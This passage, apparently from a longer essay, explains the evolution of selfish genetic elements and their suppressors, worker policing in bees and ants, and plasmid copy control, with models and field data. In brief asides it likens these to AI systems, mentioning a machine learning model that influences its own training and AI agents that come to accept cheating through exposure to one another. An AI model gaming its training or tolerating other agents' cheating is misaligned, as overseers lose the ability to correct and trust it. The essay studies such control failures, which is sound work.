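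3. Maturing sperm normally replace the proteins that their DNA winds around with others, called protamines, that pack it tightly. In sperm with a sensitive Responder, the replacement fails.
4. Those sperm never become functional. The sperm that carry SD have few repeats, so they mature and fertilize nearly all the eggs.

Edvalson and colleagues confirmed the role of the shortened gene by deleting it from an SD chromosome. The chromosome then reached only 54 per cent of offspring. It is still unclear why the repeats make a sperm vulnerable. The testes of males with one variety of SD contained about half the usual amount of small RNA molecules made from Responder, and raising Responder's activity weakened the drive. Neither result held for a second variety, even though both varieties carry the same distorter gene.

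A chromosome with both the distorter and a sensitive target would destroy itself. This combination could arise when chromosomes exchange segments, as they normally do during egg production in flies. Most SD chromosomes contain inversions, stretches of DNA that have flipped round, which block this exchange. An inversion keeps the distorter, the insensitive target and several genes that strengthen the drive on one chromosome. It also has a long-term disadvantage, because selection removes harmful mutations less effectively where chromosomes do not exchange segments.

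Genes on the fly's other chromosomes are equally common in both kinds of sperm, so they gain nothing when one kind fails, and they leave fewer copies if the male has fewer offspring as a result. A mutation in one of these genes that rescues the failing sperm can therefore spread.

Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025), in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, measured how large this advantage can be. Males with an SD chromosome left 104 offspring on average if they had no suppressor on the X chromosome, and 225 if they had one particular strong suppressor there. (A suppressor is a gene that silences a selfish genetic element elsewhere in the genome.)

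Chang and colleagues wanted to explain why SD is rare. Fruit flies carry it in most parts of the world, but its frequency is below 10 per cent in each population. They tested 90 inbred strains founded from flies caught in North Carolina. If the flies had escaped drive by losing its target, the Responder repeats, many strains should have had few repeats, but only two seemed to be insensitive. The researchers then crossed the strains with flies carrying a strong SD chromosome. Without suppressors, close to 100 per cent of the offspring would inherit SD, but in 74 of the 88 sensitive strains, the strain's own genes cut that share to below 90 per cent.

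The suppressors probably help keep SD rare, but they may not have evolved for that purpose. They are also common in a Texas population that has no SD chromosomes, and Chang and colleagues suggest that some may be older variants that happen to interfere with the drive. The researchers also attribute part of SD's rarity to the harm it does to its carriers.

### When a distorter spreads and when a suppressor does

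Scott and West model a "trait distorter", a gene that increases its own transmission by distorting some trait of the organism, such as the sex ratio of its offspring, away from the value best for the organism. The size of the distortion is k. An organism with one copy of the distorter passes it to a fraction (1 + t)/2 of its offspring, where t is 0 for fair inheritance and 1 for complete drive. The distortion lowers the organism's number of offspring from 1 to 1 − c_trait. Both t and c_trait increase with k.

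While the distorter is rare, nearly every carrier has a single copy. The distorter then leaves (1 − c_trait)(1 + t) copies for every one left by the normal version in an unaffected organism. It spreads if this product is greater than 1, which is the same as

c_trait < t(1 − c_trait)

The left side is the loss from having fewer offspring, and the right side is the gain from getting into a larger share of them. For the animal with six offspring instead of ten, c_trait is 0.4 and t is 0.8. The gene spreads because the gain, 0.48, is larger than the loss, 0.4.

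In the model, such a distorter replaces the normal version entirely. Drive then gives it no further advantage, because no normal version is left to displace, but the distorter still harms every organism.

Next, Scott and West introduce a suppressor on a different chromosome. It silences the distorter completely, costs the organism c_sup, and is active only when the distorter is present. Where everyone carries the distorter, organisms with the suppressor leave 1 − c_sup offspring and the others leave 1 − c_trait. The suppressor therefore spreads if

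c_sup < c_trait(k)

As the suppressor becomes common, the distorter loses its advantage in transmission. If the suppressor acts only when the distorter is present, organisms without the distorter also avoid the loss of fitness that suppression causes, so the distorter declines until it disappears. A suppressor that is always active instead spreads to the whole population, and the silenced distorter can remain indefinitely because it no longer has any effect.

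In one of their examples, t = 0.87k, c_trait = 0.9k^1.5 and c_sup = 0.15. Three strengths of distorter then have three different fates:

| Strength (k) | Cost to the organism (c_trait) | Gain in transmission, t(1 − c_trait) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.16 | Spreads and stays, because suppression would cost more than the distortion |
| 0.4 | 0.23 | 0.27 | Spreads, then disappears after a suppressor spreads |
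| 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.30 | Never spreads |

The suppressor becomes beneficial once k exceeds about 0.30, the value at which 0.9k^1.5 equals 0.15. The distorter can't spread if k is above about 0.47. A distorter that lasts in this example therefore reduces the organism's offspring by at most 15 per cent, the same reduction that suppression causes. If suppression reduced offspring by only 1 per cent, that limit would fall to 1 per cent and the threshold for k to about 0.05.

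How quickly a suppressor spreads also depends on how much harm it prevents. Stronger distorters usually disappear sooner, because organisms gain more by silencing them. The exception is a distorter whose transmission rises steeply with its strength while the harm to the organism hardly changes.

### Why distorters become stronger

A weak distorter would escape suppression if it stayed weak, but selection among distorters often favours stronger ones. Suppose that t = k, c_trait = k/2 and c_sup = 0.1, another set of values that Scott and West use. Selection then favours suppression once k is above 0.2. Suppose also that a distorter with a k of 0.1 has spread through the population, and a mutant with a k of 0.15 appears. The mutant's transmission advantage is 0.05, or about 0.046 after allowing for the organism's reduced number of offspring. The further loss of offspring is only 0.025, so the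 mutant replaces the original. Further small increases are favoured for the same reason. Selection acts on the immediate gain from each one, even though together they take k past 0.2, where a suppressor can spread and eliminate every version of the distorter.

Scott and West simulated this process in a population of 2,000 organisms and let the strengths of both the distorter and the suppressor mutate freely. Both strengths rose at first, and then the distorters disappeared.

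This escalation stops where a slightly stronger distorter would lose as much by harming the organism as it gained in transmission. Scott and West call that point the target strength. If the target is below the threshold for suppression, the distorter remains weak and persists. With the functions in the table, the target is about 0.30, just below the threshold, so a distorter evolving in small steps would narrowly escape suppression. A suppressor that reduced fitness by slightly less than 0.15 would eliminate it. Whether distorters bring about their own suppression therefore depends on how fast the gains level off and how much suppression reduces fitness.

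### The average over evolutionary time

Even if every strong distorter is eventually suppressed, organisms bear the full distortion until a suppressor arises. Scott and West estimate how much this matters by dividing the genome in two. A fraction θ of genes, which they call the "cabal" after Leigh, would benefit from distorting a given trait in a given direction. The remaining fraction, 1 − θ, would benefit from suppressing that distortion. New distorters arise at a rate ρ_D per gene in the cabal, and new suppressors at a rate ρ_S per gene outside it.

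Let γ be the number of genes in the genome. A new distorter appears once every 1/(θγρ_D) generations, and its suppressor follows after 1/[(1 − θ)γρ_S] generations. The trait is distorted by k during this delay and by nothing for the rest of the cycle. Dividing the delay by the length of the cycle and multiplying by k gives the long-run average distortion:

kθρ_D / [(1 − θ)ρ_S]

Genome size cancels out because a larger genome produces both distorters and suppressors more often. The formula assumes that genes spread quickly compared with the time between new mutations and that each distorter is gone before the next appears.

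Scott and West estimate that about 4 per cent of the genes in human females, those on the X chromosomes and in the mitochondria, would benefit from an excess of daughters. With θ = 0.04, k = 0.6, and distorters and suppressors arising at equal rates, the average distortion is 0.6 × 0.04/0.96, or 0.025. If distorters arise ten times as often as suppressors, it is 0.25. For the Y chromosome of *Drosophila melanogaster*, θ is only about 0.001, and the average distortion at equal rates is 0.0006.

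Distortion can be severe at times even when its average is low. Scott and West illustrate their model with a million genes and a rate of one in 100 billion per gene per generation for both kinds of mutation. With θ at 0.04, a distorter would arise every 2.5 million generations and go unsuppressed for about 104,000 of them. The organism would be free of distortion about 96 per cent of the time and bear the full distortion of 0.6 the rest of the time. If distorters arose ten times as often, it would bear the full distortion about 42 per cent of the time.

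Scott and West also ran simulations in which several distorters could be present at once. With a small cabal, distorters rarely overlapped and the formula still held. With a cabal close to half of the genome, larger genomes had more distortion if each distorter needed its own suppressor, but less if a suppressor of one distorter also partly silenced others.

### What the model takes for granted

The most important assumption is that most of the genome shares an interest and can act on it through mutation. Fair meiosis creates the shared interest, because genes with equal chances of transmission all do best when the organism does. Scott and West define the organism's interest as that of the majority of its genes, so θ can never exceed one half.

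A shared interest in suppressing cheats has no effect unless a suitable mutation occurs. The conditions for spread compare the benefits and disadvantages of a suppressor that already exists. The time until one appears depends on the rate ρ_S, and if ρ_S is close to zero, the delay in the formula is effectively endless. Any comparison with a machine learning model that influences its own training would need counterparts to both the shared interest and the supply of suppressors.

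Scott and West assume that suppression is complete and that silencing a strong distorter lowers fitness no more than silencing a weak one, because cells often use existing machinery to silence a gene before it produces any protein. They also assume that a suppressor of one version of a distorter works equally well on stronger versions. This excludes mutations that let a distorter escape suppression, although new distorters can still arise elsewhere in the genome.

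Scott and West's model excludes transposable elements. It also excludes SD, which gains by killing rival sperm rather than by changing a trait of the fly. Scott and West argue that a mutation that reduces the harm done by such a driver benefits the driver as well as other genes, so the conflict does not last. A trait distorter, however, can't stop the harm without losing its advantage. The offspring counts from Chang and colleagues suggest that this distinction is less sharp. Fertility doubled when a suppressor rescued the sperm, so much of SD's harm seems to come from the killing on which its advantage depends.

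Scott and West built three more specific models to test whether the results depend on the details of transmission. They modeled an X chromosome that skews the sex ratio, a gene active only when it comes from the mother, and a bacterial gene carried on a mobile piece of DNA. In all three models, distorters either had little effect or were suppressed.

### Dox and the suppressor made from it

The closest thing to a test case is Dox, a driver on the X chromosome of the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, because biologists know both Dox and its suppressor at the level of DNA. A male passes his X to his daughters and his Y to his sons, and Dox prevents sperm with a Y chromosome from developing properly. Tao, Araripe and colleagues (2007), in *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans. II*, found that about 80 per cent of a male's offspring are daughters when nothing suppresses Dox.

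Genes on chromosomes other than the X and Y pass equally to sons and daughters. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so when females outnumber males, the average male leaves more offspring than the average female. A gene that restores the production of sons then has an advantage, and a larger one if it also prevents the loss of sperm.

*A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans. I* (Tao, Masly and colleagues, 2007) showed that the suppressor, Nmy, originated from Dox itself. A cell copied part of a Dox RNA transcript back into DNA and inserted it on chromosome 3. A later duplication left Nmy with two nearly identical stretches of 345 DNA letters facing in opposite directions, so its RNA folds back on itself into a double-stranded hairpin. The cell cuts the hairpin into pieces about 21 letters long, which match the RNA of Dox and guide the cell's machinery to destroy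 it. Tao and colleagues also found a version of Nmy that had lost one of the two stretches and no longer suppressed Dox.

Later experiments confirmed that Nmy silences Dox. *Essential and recurrent roles for hairpin RNAs* reports that disabling Nmy released Dox from suppression in the testes and reduced the number of sons. Males without Nmy fathered a normal ratio of sons to daughters if their X chromosome carried certain natural deletions in genes of the Dox family. Tao and colleagues had already found that males with neither a working Dox nor a working Nmy made normal sperm, as expected if Nmy's main role is to silence Dox.

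Dox and Nmy fit several parts of the theory. Dox is a strong distorter, Nmy is on a chromosome that does not share Dox's gain, and Nmy suppresses Dox by acting on RNA before the cell makes any protein. But nobody seems to have measured what Nmy costs the fly. Scott and West think the cost is probably negligible, so the comparison between c_sup and c_trait relies on an assumed cost, although the distortion was measured.

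The model fits less well with what happened after Nmy spread. Under the model, a distorter should disappear once a suppressor that responds to its presence becomes common. But Tao and colleagues found the insertion that contains Dox in seven of the eight *D. simulans* strains they examined, although a deletion had disabled it in at least one of these. This is closer to the case in which the suppressor is always active and the silenced distorter remains. Some chromosomes still lack a working suppressor. In one laboratory stock, about 6 per cent of the copies at Nmy's position were broken, and some chromosomes in a Massachusetts population had no Nmy at all.

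There are also other genes like Dox. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) counts five related genes on the X chromosome of *D. simulans* and 12 in each of two close relatives, all of which seem to have arisen within about 250,000 years. Each species also has two hairpin suppressors, which appear to silence different members of the family. In *D. simulans*, disabling the second suppressor makes males sterile. So the sex ratio in these flies has returned to normal, but the flies now depend on the suppressors continuing to silence the other genes.

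Scott and West cite other evidence from fruit flies. *D. simulans* populations with stronger sex-ratio distorters tend to have stronger suppression, and laboratory populations of two species evolved suppression when researchers exposed them to a driving X chromosome. Crosses between species can produce skewed sex ratios because they separate hidden distorters from their suppressors.

*Ancient gene drives* (Price, Verspoor and Wedell 2019) describes how Paris, another driver in *D. simulans*, spread from south-east Africa to the Indian Ocean islands and Egypt over about two decades. Populations became strongly female-biased soon after it arrived. Suppressors on the Y chromosome and elsewhere followed within years and restored the sex ratio. This supports the prediction that suppressors spread against strong distorters, but it does not test the formula for the long-run average, which would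 require estimates of how often new distorters and suppressors arise.

### Drivers that have lasted

A count of known drivers cannot show how often suppression succeeds, because some drivers are much easier to find than others. An active driver on a sex chromosome produces an obvious excess of sons or daughters, but a driver that is silent, or that every member of the species carries, may be found only when biologists cross different populations. Presgraves and colleagues warn that the best-known cases may therefore be unrepresentative. Still, at least two strong drivers appear to have gone unsuppressed for a very long time, and even one is a problem for the theory.

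The SR chromosome is a driving X chromosome in the North American fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. It kills nearly all sperm with a Y chromosome, so males that carry it have daughters and no fertile sons. Its distinctive arrangement of inversions is more than a million years old. SR reaches a frequency of about 30 per cent near the border between the United States and Mexico, becomes rarer further north, and is absent from Canada. This pattern has hardly changed since the 1930s.

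Price and colleagues go through the possible reasons for the lack of suppression and find most of them wanting:

- **Biologists may have missed the suppressors.** Large studies in the 1940s, 1970s, 1980s and 2010s should have detected them, especially since researchers looked in the places where SR is common.
- **SR may do too little harm.** In laboratory populations, however, it can spread rapidly and cause extinction through a shortage of males.
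- **The species may be unable to evolve suppression.** An isolated subspecies has completely suppressed a different, younger driver.
- **The right mutation may not have happened yet.** The flies are abundant, breed several times a year and have had a very long time in which to produce it.

That leaves the possibility that SR has become too hard to suppress. Its inversions cause more than 2,100 genes to be inherited together. Price and colleagues suggest that SR may have met a series of suppressors in the past and accumulated genes that overcame each of them, until no single mutation could stop it. But they point out that once the old suppressors had disappeared, the genes that overcame them would have no use, and selection should favour SR chromosomes that had lost any of these genes that reduced fitness. Nobody has yet identified the genes responsible for the drive, so the explanation remains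 speculative.

The other case is the *t* haplotype of house mice, a variant of chromosome 17 that males with one copy pass to 90 to 100 per cent of their offspring. Like SD, it depends on a difference between sperm. Several of its genes make products that interfere with a protein needed for swimming, and these products reach all the developing sperm. Another of its genes makes a resistant version of the protein, which stays in the sperm that carry the gene and partly restores their swimming. Five inversions keep these genes together. Presgraves and colleagues describe both *t* and SR as apparently ancient, and report that extensive searches have found no suppressors for either, apart from one possible exception for *t*.

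The condition for a suppressor to spread presupposes that a suppressor exists, so these cases are consistent with it. They do undermine the expectation that a suppressor will soon appear. Scott and West claim only that suppression is the usual outcome, and in their formula SR and *t* would correspond to a very low ρ_S. The model cannot predict which drivers will have a very low ρ_S. If Price and colleagues are right about SR, ρ_S can also fall during a long conflict, as the driver accumulates defences that a new suppressor would have to overcome.

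Neither driver has taken over its species, although an unsuppressed distorter in Scott and West's model always does. This is partly because the model assumes that two copies of the distorter harm an organism no more than one, whereas mice with two copies of the *t* haplotype die or are sterile, depending on the variant. As *t* becomes more common, more mice inherit it from both parents, and this stops its spread. The share of mice that carry it ranges from zero to about 30 per cent, depending on the population. It is harder to explain what keeps SR from taking over. SR males make fewer sperm, but still enough to keep females highly fertile, and Price and colleagues consider several other influences, such as females mating with more than one male. In both species something limits the driver without suppressing it, so it continues to harm the organisms that carry it.

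A third kind of persistence involves families of drivers, such as the *wtf* genes in fission yeast. Each *wtf* driver kills the spores that lack it by making a poison that reaches all the spores and an antidote that protects only those that inherit the gene. *Veni, vidi, vici*, a 2018 review, judged that the family had probably arisen recently, since its members change so quickly. *The wtf meiotic driver gene family has unexpectedly persisted* (De Carvalho, Jia and colleagues, 2022) instead put the family's age at more than 100 million years.

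The *wtf* drivers have lasted this long despite suppression. Some members of the family have lost the poison and make only the antidote, so they protect spores from a related driver. But new drivers keep appearing. The genes have spread to new places in the genome, where they can drive again, and one laboratory strain has 25 *wtf* genes. *Evolutionary Modes of wtf Meiotic Driver Genes in Schizosaccharomyces pombe*, a study of nearly 1,000 *wtf* genes from 31 natural strains, found that defunct copies can also start working again. This happens through gene conversion, in which the cell overwrites one stretch of DNA with the sequence of a similar one.

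For the *wtf* genes, the supply of new drivers seems to matter more than the survival of any one driver. Copying and revival raise what Scott and West call ρ_D. Their formula concerns trait distorters, so it does not apply directly to spore killers, but it shows why supply matters. When distorters arose ten times as fast as suppressors, average distortion was ten times as high, even though a suppressor eventually stopped every distorter.

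## Policing by fellow members

A suppressor gene stops another gene from gaining at the organism's expense. Members of an animal group can restrain one another in a similar way. In the best-known case, some honeybee workers lay eggs and other workers eat the eggs. Biologists call this policing, which is any action by some members of a group that reduces what others can gain by competing within it. Policing can limit conflict among members that are not close relatives, but it usually takes effort, and a member that leaves the effort to others still benefits.

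### Why a worker eats another worker's egg

A honeybee worker cannot mate, but her unfertilized eggs can develop into sons. A male honeybee gets all his genes from his mother.

Whether a worker gains by destroying another worker's egg depends on whether she shares more genes with the queen's sons or with other workers' sons. Every gene in a queen's son came from the queen, and the worker has a one in two chance of having inherited the same gene from her, so the worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 1/2.

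Now pick a gene from another worker's son. Half of the time it came from the queen by way of that worker, and the chance that the first worker also has it is again 1/2. The other half of the time it came from that worker's father. He had only one set of genes to pass on, so the first worker has the gene if she shares that father and lacks it if she doesn't (assuming that the queen's mates are unrelated). If two workers share a father with probability 1/n, the relatedness to other workers' sons is

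1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/n = 1/4 + 1/(2n)

The number n is the queen's effective number of mates. It equals the actual number if every mate fathers the same share of her daughters, and is lower otherwise. If a queen has three mates, and one fathers 80 per cent of her daughters while the others father 10 per cent each, n is about 1.5.

| Effective number of mates (n) | Relatedness to the queen's sons | Relatedness to other workers' sons | Does eating workers' eggs pay? |
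|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | No |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | No difference |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Yes |

Workers therefore benefit from policing when n is greater than 2, a rule that *Evolution of worker policing* (2016) traces to a 1984 paper by Starr. The rule assumes that each destroyed egg makes room for one more of the queen's sons. If ten destroyed eggs made room for only five, a worker in a colony where n is 10 would give up 10 × 0.30 = 3 units of relatedness for 5 × 0.50 = 2.5, and would do better to leave the eggs alone.

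On the same scale, a worker's relatedness to her own sons is 1. She can therefore gain both by laying eggs and by eating her sisters' eggs. Either behaviour can spread without making the colony more productive. As Frank points out, this kind of policing shifts reproduction from one class of individuals to another, and any improvement in the group's efficiency would be a further effect.

Efficiency probably favors policing in some species, because workers that lay eggs may do less of the colony's work. Ants in a *Platythyrea punctata* colony are clones, so workers have no genetic reason to prefer one mother's offspring to another's, yet they attack nestmates that begin to reproduce. Workers of the wasp *Dolichovespula norwegica* eat one another's eggs, although they are more closely related to the males from those eggs than to the queen's sons. The relatedness rule predicts where selection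 should favor policing when all else is equal, but it does not explain every case.

### Counting the eggs that disappear

Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males, so the rule predicts policing. In *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989), Ratnieks and Visscher reported experiments in which workers discriminated strongly against male eggs laid by other workers. Fewer than one in 100 worker-laid eggs survived to develop. The bees treated the queen's larvae and workers' larvae alike, so policing stops once the eggs hatch. Only about one adult male in 1,000 is a worker's son.

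That last figure could mean that workers rarely lay eggs or that they lay eggs that are then lost. To distinguish these, Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, used four colonies in which the queen had an uncommon version of an enzyme and most of the workers also had a second version, from their fathers. A newly laid egg contains only its mother's versions, so any egg with the second one had to be a worker's. Visscher put combs for rearing males into the hives and collected the eggs after two hours or a night.

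Eight of the 413 eggs from the two-hour collections could not have come from the queen, compared with four of the 1,549 overnight eggs. To measure how quickly workers removed eggs, Visscher placed 92 worker-laid eggs in two of the colonies and counted the survivors every 15 minutes. The workers removed about 2.6 per cent of the remaining eggs each minute, a rate that would clear half of them in less than half an hour. After correcting for eggs that had already disappeared and for workers' eggs that looked like the queen's, he estimated that workers lay about 7 per cent of a colony's male eggs, though the data were consistent with anything from about 4 to 14 per cent.

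Visscher concluded that "ongoing antagonistic interactions" maintain the cooperation in a hive. A count of adult males would reveal almost none of this conflict, because few worker-laid eggs survive to hatch. Policing also seems to weaken as eggs get older. If workers kept removing worker-laid eggs at 2.6 per cent a minute, practically none would last the three days until hatching, but a few do. Either the eggs lose whatever distinguishes them from the queen's, or the workers become less selective.

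Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared ten wasp species and the honeybee in *Enforced altruism in insect societies* (2006) and found that fewer workers laid eggs in species where policing was more effective. This is what one would expect if workers refrain from laying largely because of policing. Policing also tended to be less effective in species whose workers were more closely related, so high relatedness alone cannot explain why so few workers lay. However, eleven species are a small sample, and a correlation cannot show whether strict policing came before or after the workers' restraint.

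A worker whose eggs almost always get eaten gains next to nothing by laying them, so selection favours workers that put their effort into the colony. *When Resistance Is Useless* (2004) calls this response "acquiescence". Frank noted in 2003 that nobody had yet demonstrated such a shift, but comparing wasps and honeybees provides some evidence for it.

Workers that submit to policing can still reproduce if circumstances change. When a honeybee colony loses its queen and fails to rear another, policing normally stops, many workers begin to lay, and the colony raises a last batch of males before it dies out. But Châline, Martin and Ratnieks, in *Worker policing persists in a hopelessly queenless honey bee colony (Apis mellifera)*, describe a colony that kept policing in this situation even though 12.6 per cent of its workers had active ovaries.

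### When policing has a cost

Eating an egg probably costs a bee very little. Frank published a more general model in 1995, in which policing is costly and benefits the whole group, and Frank explained it in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary* (1996). It extends his model of competition within groups, where each individual has a level of competitiveness, z, and selection without policing settles at z* = 1 − r. Each individual now also puts some effort, a, into policing, at a cost of c per unit. Its fitness is

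w = [ā − ca + (1 − ā)z/z̄] × [1 − (1 − ā)z̄]

where ā and z̄ are the averages in its group. The first bracket is the individual's share of the group's resources. Policing ensures that members divide a fraction ā of the resources equally, and they compete for the rest. The second bracket is the group's productivity, which falls only as far as competition escapes policing.

Suppose that nobody polices, so that everyone has a fitness of r, and that a rare mutant puts a small effort, a, into policing. Its relatives are likely to carry the same gene, so the average in its group rises to ra. The mutant's fitness is then

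r × (1 − ca) × [1 + (1 − r)a]

The mutant loses fitness in the first bracket and gains it in the second, because its group is more productive. When a is small, the gain exceeds the loss and policing invades if r < 1 − c.

If relatedness is 0.4 and full policing lowers a member's fitness by 20%, fitness without any policing is 0.4. A mutant that polices at a level of a = 0.1 has a fitness of 0.4 × 0.98 × 1.06, or about 0.416, so policing spreads. Once everyone polices fully (a = 1), competition no longer reduces the group's output. Each member loses only the 20% from policing, so fitness is 0.8, twice the original level.

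Low relatedness helps policing to invade, even though the benefits go to the rest of the group. Brandvain and Wade explained why by adding policing to their genetic model of full-sibling and half-sibling families. If competition is held at the same level in both, full siblings evolve more policing. With competition (z) at 0.7 and the cost of policing (c) at 0.4, for example, their equations give a policing level of 0.55 for full siblings and 0.16 for half siblings. But half siblings compete harder than full siblings, so policing can prevent more waste among them. When c is 0.6, policing can invade among half siblings but not among full siblings, whose self-restraint already prevents much of the waste. Brandvain and Wade conclude that policing, like self-restraint, evolves by kin selection and is not an alternative to it.

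### A control with nothing left to do

Policing in Frank's model also changes how selection acts on competitiveness. Suppose that everyone has the same z and a, and that one individual becomes slightly more competitive. Its fitness changes, per unit of extra competitiveness, by

(1 − a) × {(1 − r)[1 − (1 − a)z]/z − r(1 − ca)}

When policing is complete, 1 − a is zero, so the whole expression is zero. An individual then gains or loses nothing by being more or less competitive, and selection no longer acts on z.

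The same calculation for policing shows how fitness changes with a little more of it. When a = 1, the change per unit is

r(1 − c)z − c

Full policing lasts only while z is at least c/[r(1 − c)], which is 0.625 when r is 0.4 and c is 0.2. Below that threshold, individuals that police slightly less do better. Competition has no effect while policing is complete, so z here measures how hard members would compete if they could.

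At first z is likely to be well above the threshold. As policing rises towards 1, a growing part of each individual's competitive effort goes into overcoming it, and selection pushes z towards (1 − r)/[r(1 − c)], or 1.875 in this example. If policing then suddenly stopped, a z of 1.875 would push productivity, 1 − z, below zero, which in practice means that the group would collapse. Frank compares such a group to a deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure is harmless until someone brings the fish to the surface. While policing continued, an observer would see equal shares and no competition, and might wrongly conclude that the group no longer needed policing.

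Control can also fail more slowly. Selection does not act on z under full policing, so mutations can gradually change it in either direction. Suppose that z drifts down to 0.5. Full policing then lowers fitness more than it raises it, and selection reduces policing to about 0.71. Some competition returns, and average fitness drops from 0.80 to about 0.73. At that level of policing, selection favours a z of about 1.17, so competitiveness starts to rise again. Once z passes 0.625, selection again favours full policing. Control is therefore restored in the model, but only after competition has returned, and only if the necessary mutations arise.

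When members do not visibly compete, they may be as competitive as ever but held back by policing, or they may have become so uncompetitive that policing is about to decay. Measuring what they do when policing is weaker can distinguish the two cases. Honeybee colonies that lose their queen come close to such a test, although losing the queen also changes what a worker can gain by laying eggs.

This version unrealistically lets individuals become more competitive without using any resources. In Frank's second version, competitiveness does use resources. Heavy policing then makes that investment wasteful, so z falls, and the benefit of policing falls with it. Policing and competitiveness often settle at intermediate levels. This seems closer to what happens in honeybees, where most workers do not lay eggs, but a few do, and their sisters continue to eat those eggs.

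### Free-riders and the members who pay

Everyone in a group benefits from policing, including members who do none. Brandvain and Wade found that police and free-riders can coexist in stable mixtures. New mutations can move such a population towards Frank's result, in which everyone polices fully. But when competitiveness is also evolving, the mutations have to arise in the right order. A gene for more policing may disappear because competition is not yet intense enough to make it worthwhile.

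Brandvain and Wade estimate that a population needs on the order of 1/μ² generations to reach the outcome that selection favours in the long run, where μ is the mutation rate. At a mutation rate of one in 100,000 per generation, that is around 10 billion generations. They doubt that many species last that long, and they expect species to differ widely in how much they police. A population may be far from the long-run outcome, and a formula for that outcome does not show how far.

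Free-riding is a particular problem if policing brings no immediate benefit. Frank's 2003 review includes a model in which cooperators pay a cost to expel selfish members and gain only later, from living in a more cooperative group. Expulsion can spread from rarity if

c < K(d − r)/(1 − d)

where c is now the cost of expelling others, d is the cost of cooperating, and K is the weight of the later period relative to the first. If d is 0.3 and both periods count equally, expulsion spreads at costs up to about 0.29 when relatedness is 0.1, but only up to 0.07 when relatedness is 0.25. At a relatedness of 0.3 or more it cannot spread at any cost, because most members are already cooperating. Those who pay for expulsion still do worse than cooperators in the same group who leave it to others. It spreads because groups with more of it do better later on.

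When Frank let resources vary among group members, small differences had a large effect on who did the policing. In one example, half of each group has 7.5 per cent more resources than average, half has 7.5 per cent less, and each unit of policing uses 0.1 of the average member's resources. Each stronger member contributes 1.5 units, twice the group average, and the weaker members contribute none. This leaves each stronger member with 1.075 − 0.15 = 0.925, exactly what each weaker member has, and both halves invest equally in competing. The stronger members do the policing because the same effort takes a smaller fraction of their resources. Frank found these results numerically and did not prove that they hold in general.

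This fits a pattern in other anim
 groups, where the dominant members do most of the punishing. *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment* reports this pattern and explains that dominant animals control the food and much of the breeding, so they gain the most when others cooperate. In Frank's example, by contrast, the strong end up no better off than the weak. Dominant animals may also punish more because their victims are less likely to retaliate, so the observation does not favour Frank's explanation over the others.

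### Is it punishment at all?

Egg-eating in honeybees is unusually well documented. In many other animals, it is unclear whether any members cheat and whether apparent punishment discourages cheating. *No evidence for punishment in communally nursing female house mice* reports that females sharing the nursing of their litters did not punish "lazy" partners. They also did not nurse longer to compensate for a partner's absence, at least within 12 hours. According to the paper, punishment has been shown to stabilize shared care of the young in only a few cases, and it seems to play no part in a growing number of species.

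Some researchers prefer the word "harassment" for much of what others call punishment. Aggression often changes an animal's behaviour immediately, but there is little evidence of a lasting change. Similarly, idleness is cheating only if the idle animal gains offspring at the expense of the group. The animal may instead be ill, young or saving its energy.

Policing can be a form of competition. In the ant *Temnothorax unifasciatus*, workers that have lost their queen form a hierarchy, and those at the top attack lower-ranking rivals. The attacks reduce egg-laying, but the aggressors are protecting their own reproduction. Some biologists have proposed that worker policing, which now limits conflict within insect colonies, began this way, with egg-layers destroying their competitors' eggs.

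### Getting past the police

Workers cannot see who laid an egg, so they rely on signs such as the chemicals on its surface. In a few honeybee colonies, which biologists call "anarchic", workers lay eggs although a queen is present, and other workers fail to remove many of these eggs, apparently because they carry chemicals like those on the queen's eggs. A worker that lays such eggs has more sons at the colony's expense, so selection within colonies favours the trait, while selection between colonies opposes it.

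Workers that police one another's eggs can also change which eggs they accept. In *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus*, researchers kept groups of worker ants without a queen and gave them queen-laid eggs, worker-laid eggs or no eggs. At the start, no more than 4 per cent of test eggs laid by workers survived for 24 hours in any treatment. By the ninth week, 77 per cent survived among ants that had lived with worker-laid eggs, compared with 24 per cent among those that had lived with queen-laid eggs and 18 per cent among those that had lived with none. Acceptance rose in every treatment, so the missing queen or the passage of time may have contributed, but most of the increase among ants that had lived with worker-laid eggs came from exposure to those eggs. AI agents that learn from one another whether to reject cheating could similarly come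 to accept it through exposure.

A third possibility is to enforce a rule on others without following it. Plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria, are well placed to do this. Many plasmids produce an inhibitor that slows the copying of every plasmid in the cell. The inhibitor accumulates as the number of copies rises, which keeps that number roughly constant. A plasmid that still made the inhibitor but no longer responded to it would slow the copying of other plasmids while multiplying freely itself.

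In *The Evolution of Collective Restraint*, Kentzoglanakis, García López and colleagues (2013) simulated plasmids in which three traits could evolve: basic copying rate, production of a copying inhibitor (policing) and sensitivity to that inhibitor (obedience). The plasmids carried a gene useful to the cell, but each plasmid copy also slowed the cell's growth. At the start, they neither made the inhibitor nor responded to it. On average over 50 runs, policing and obedience both evolved, even though mutation could produce plasmids that policed without obeying and selection within cells favoured them.

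Disobedience failed to spread because the plasmids could not move from one cell to another. Each cell received all its plasmids from a single parent cell, so those within a cell were nearly identical, while differences between cells were about ten times as large. A cell with disobedient plasmids grew more slowly and left fewer descendants, and therefore fewer copies of its plasmids. In a separate test, Kentzoglanakis and colleagues competed plasmids that were insensitive to the inhibitor against plasmids with the full control system. The insensitive type quickly disappeared in every case, whether the two types began in the same cells or in different ones.

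The damage was greater when making the inhibitor slowed the cell's growth. The plasmids then evolved to make less of it. They remained as sensitive to it as before, or slightly more so, and their basic rate of copying fell, but this only partly made up for the reduced inhibitor. Cells divided more slowly, and more of their daughters had no plasmids. Kentzoglanakis and colleagues also expect control to be less precise in plasmids that can move between cells, because such plasmids depend less on their current cell's success.

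## Parts that can no longer reproduce alone

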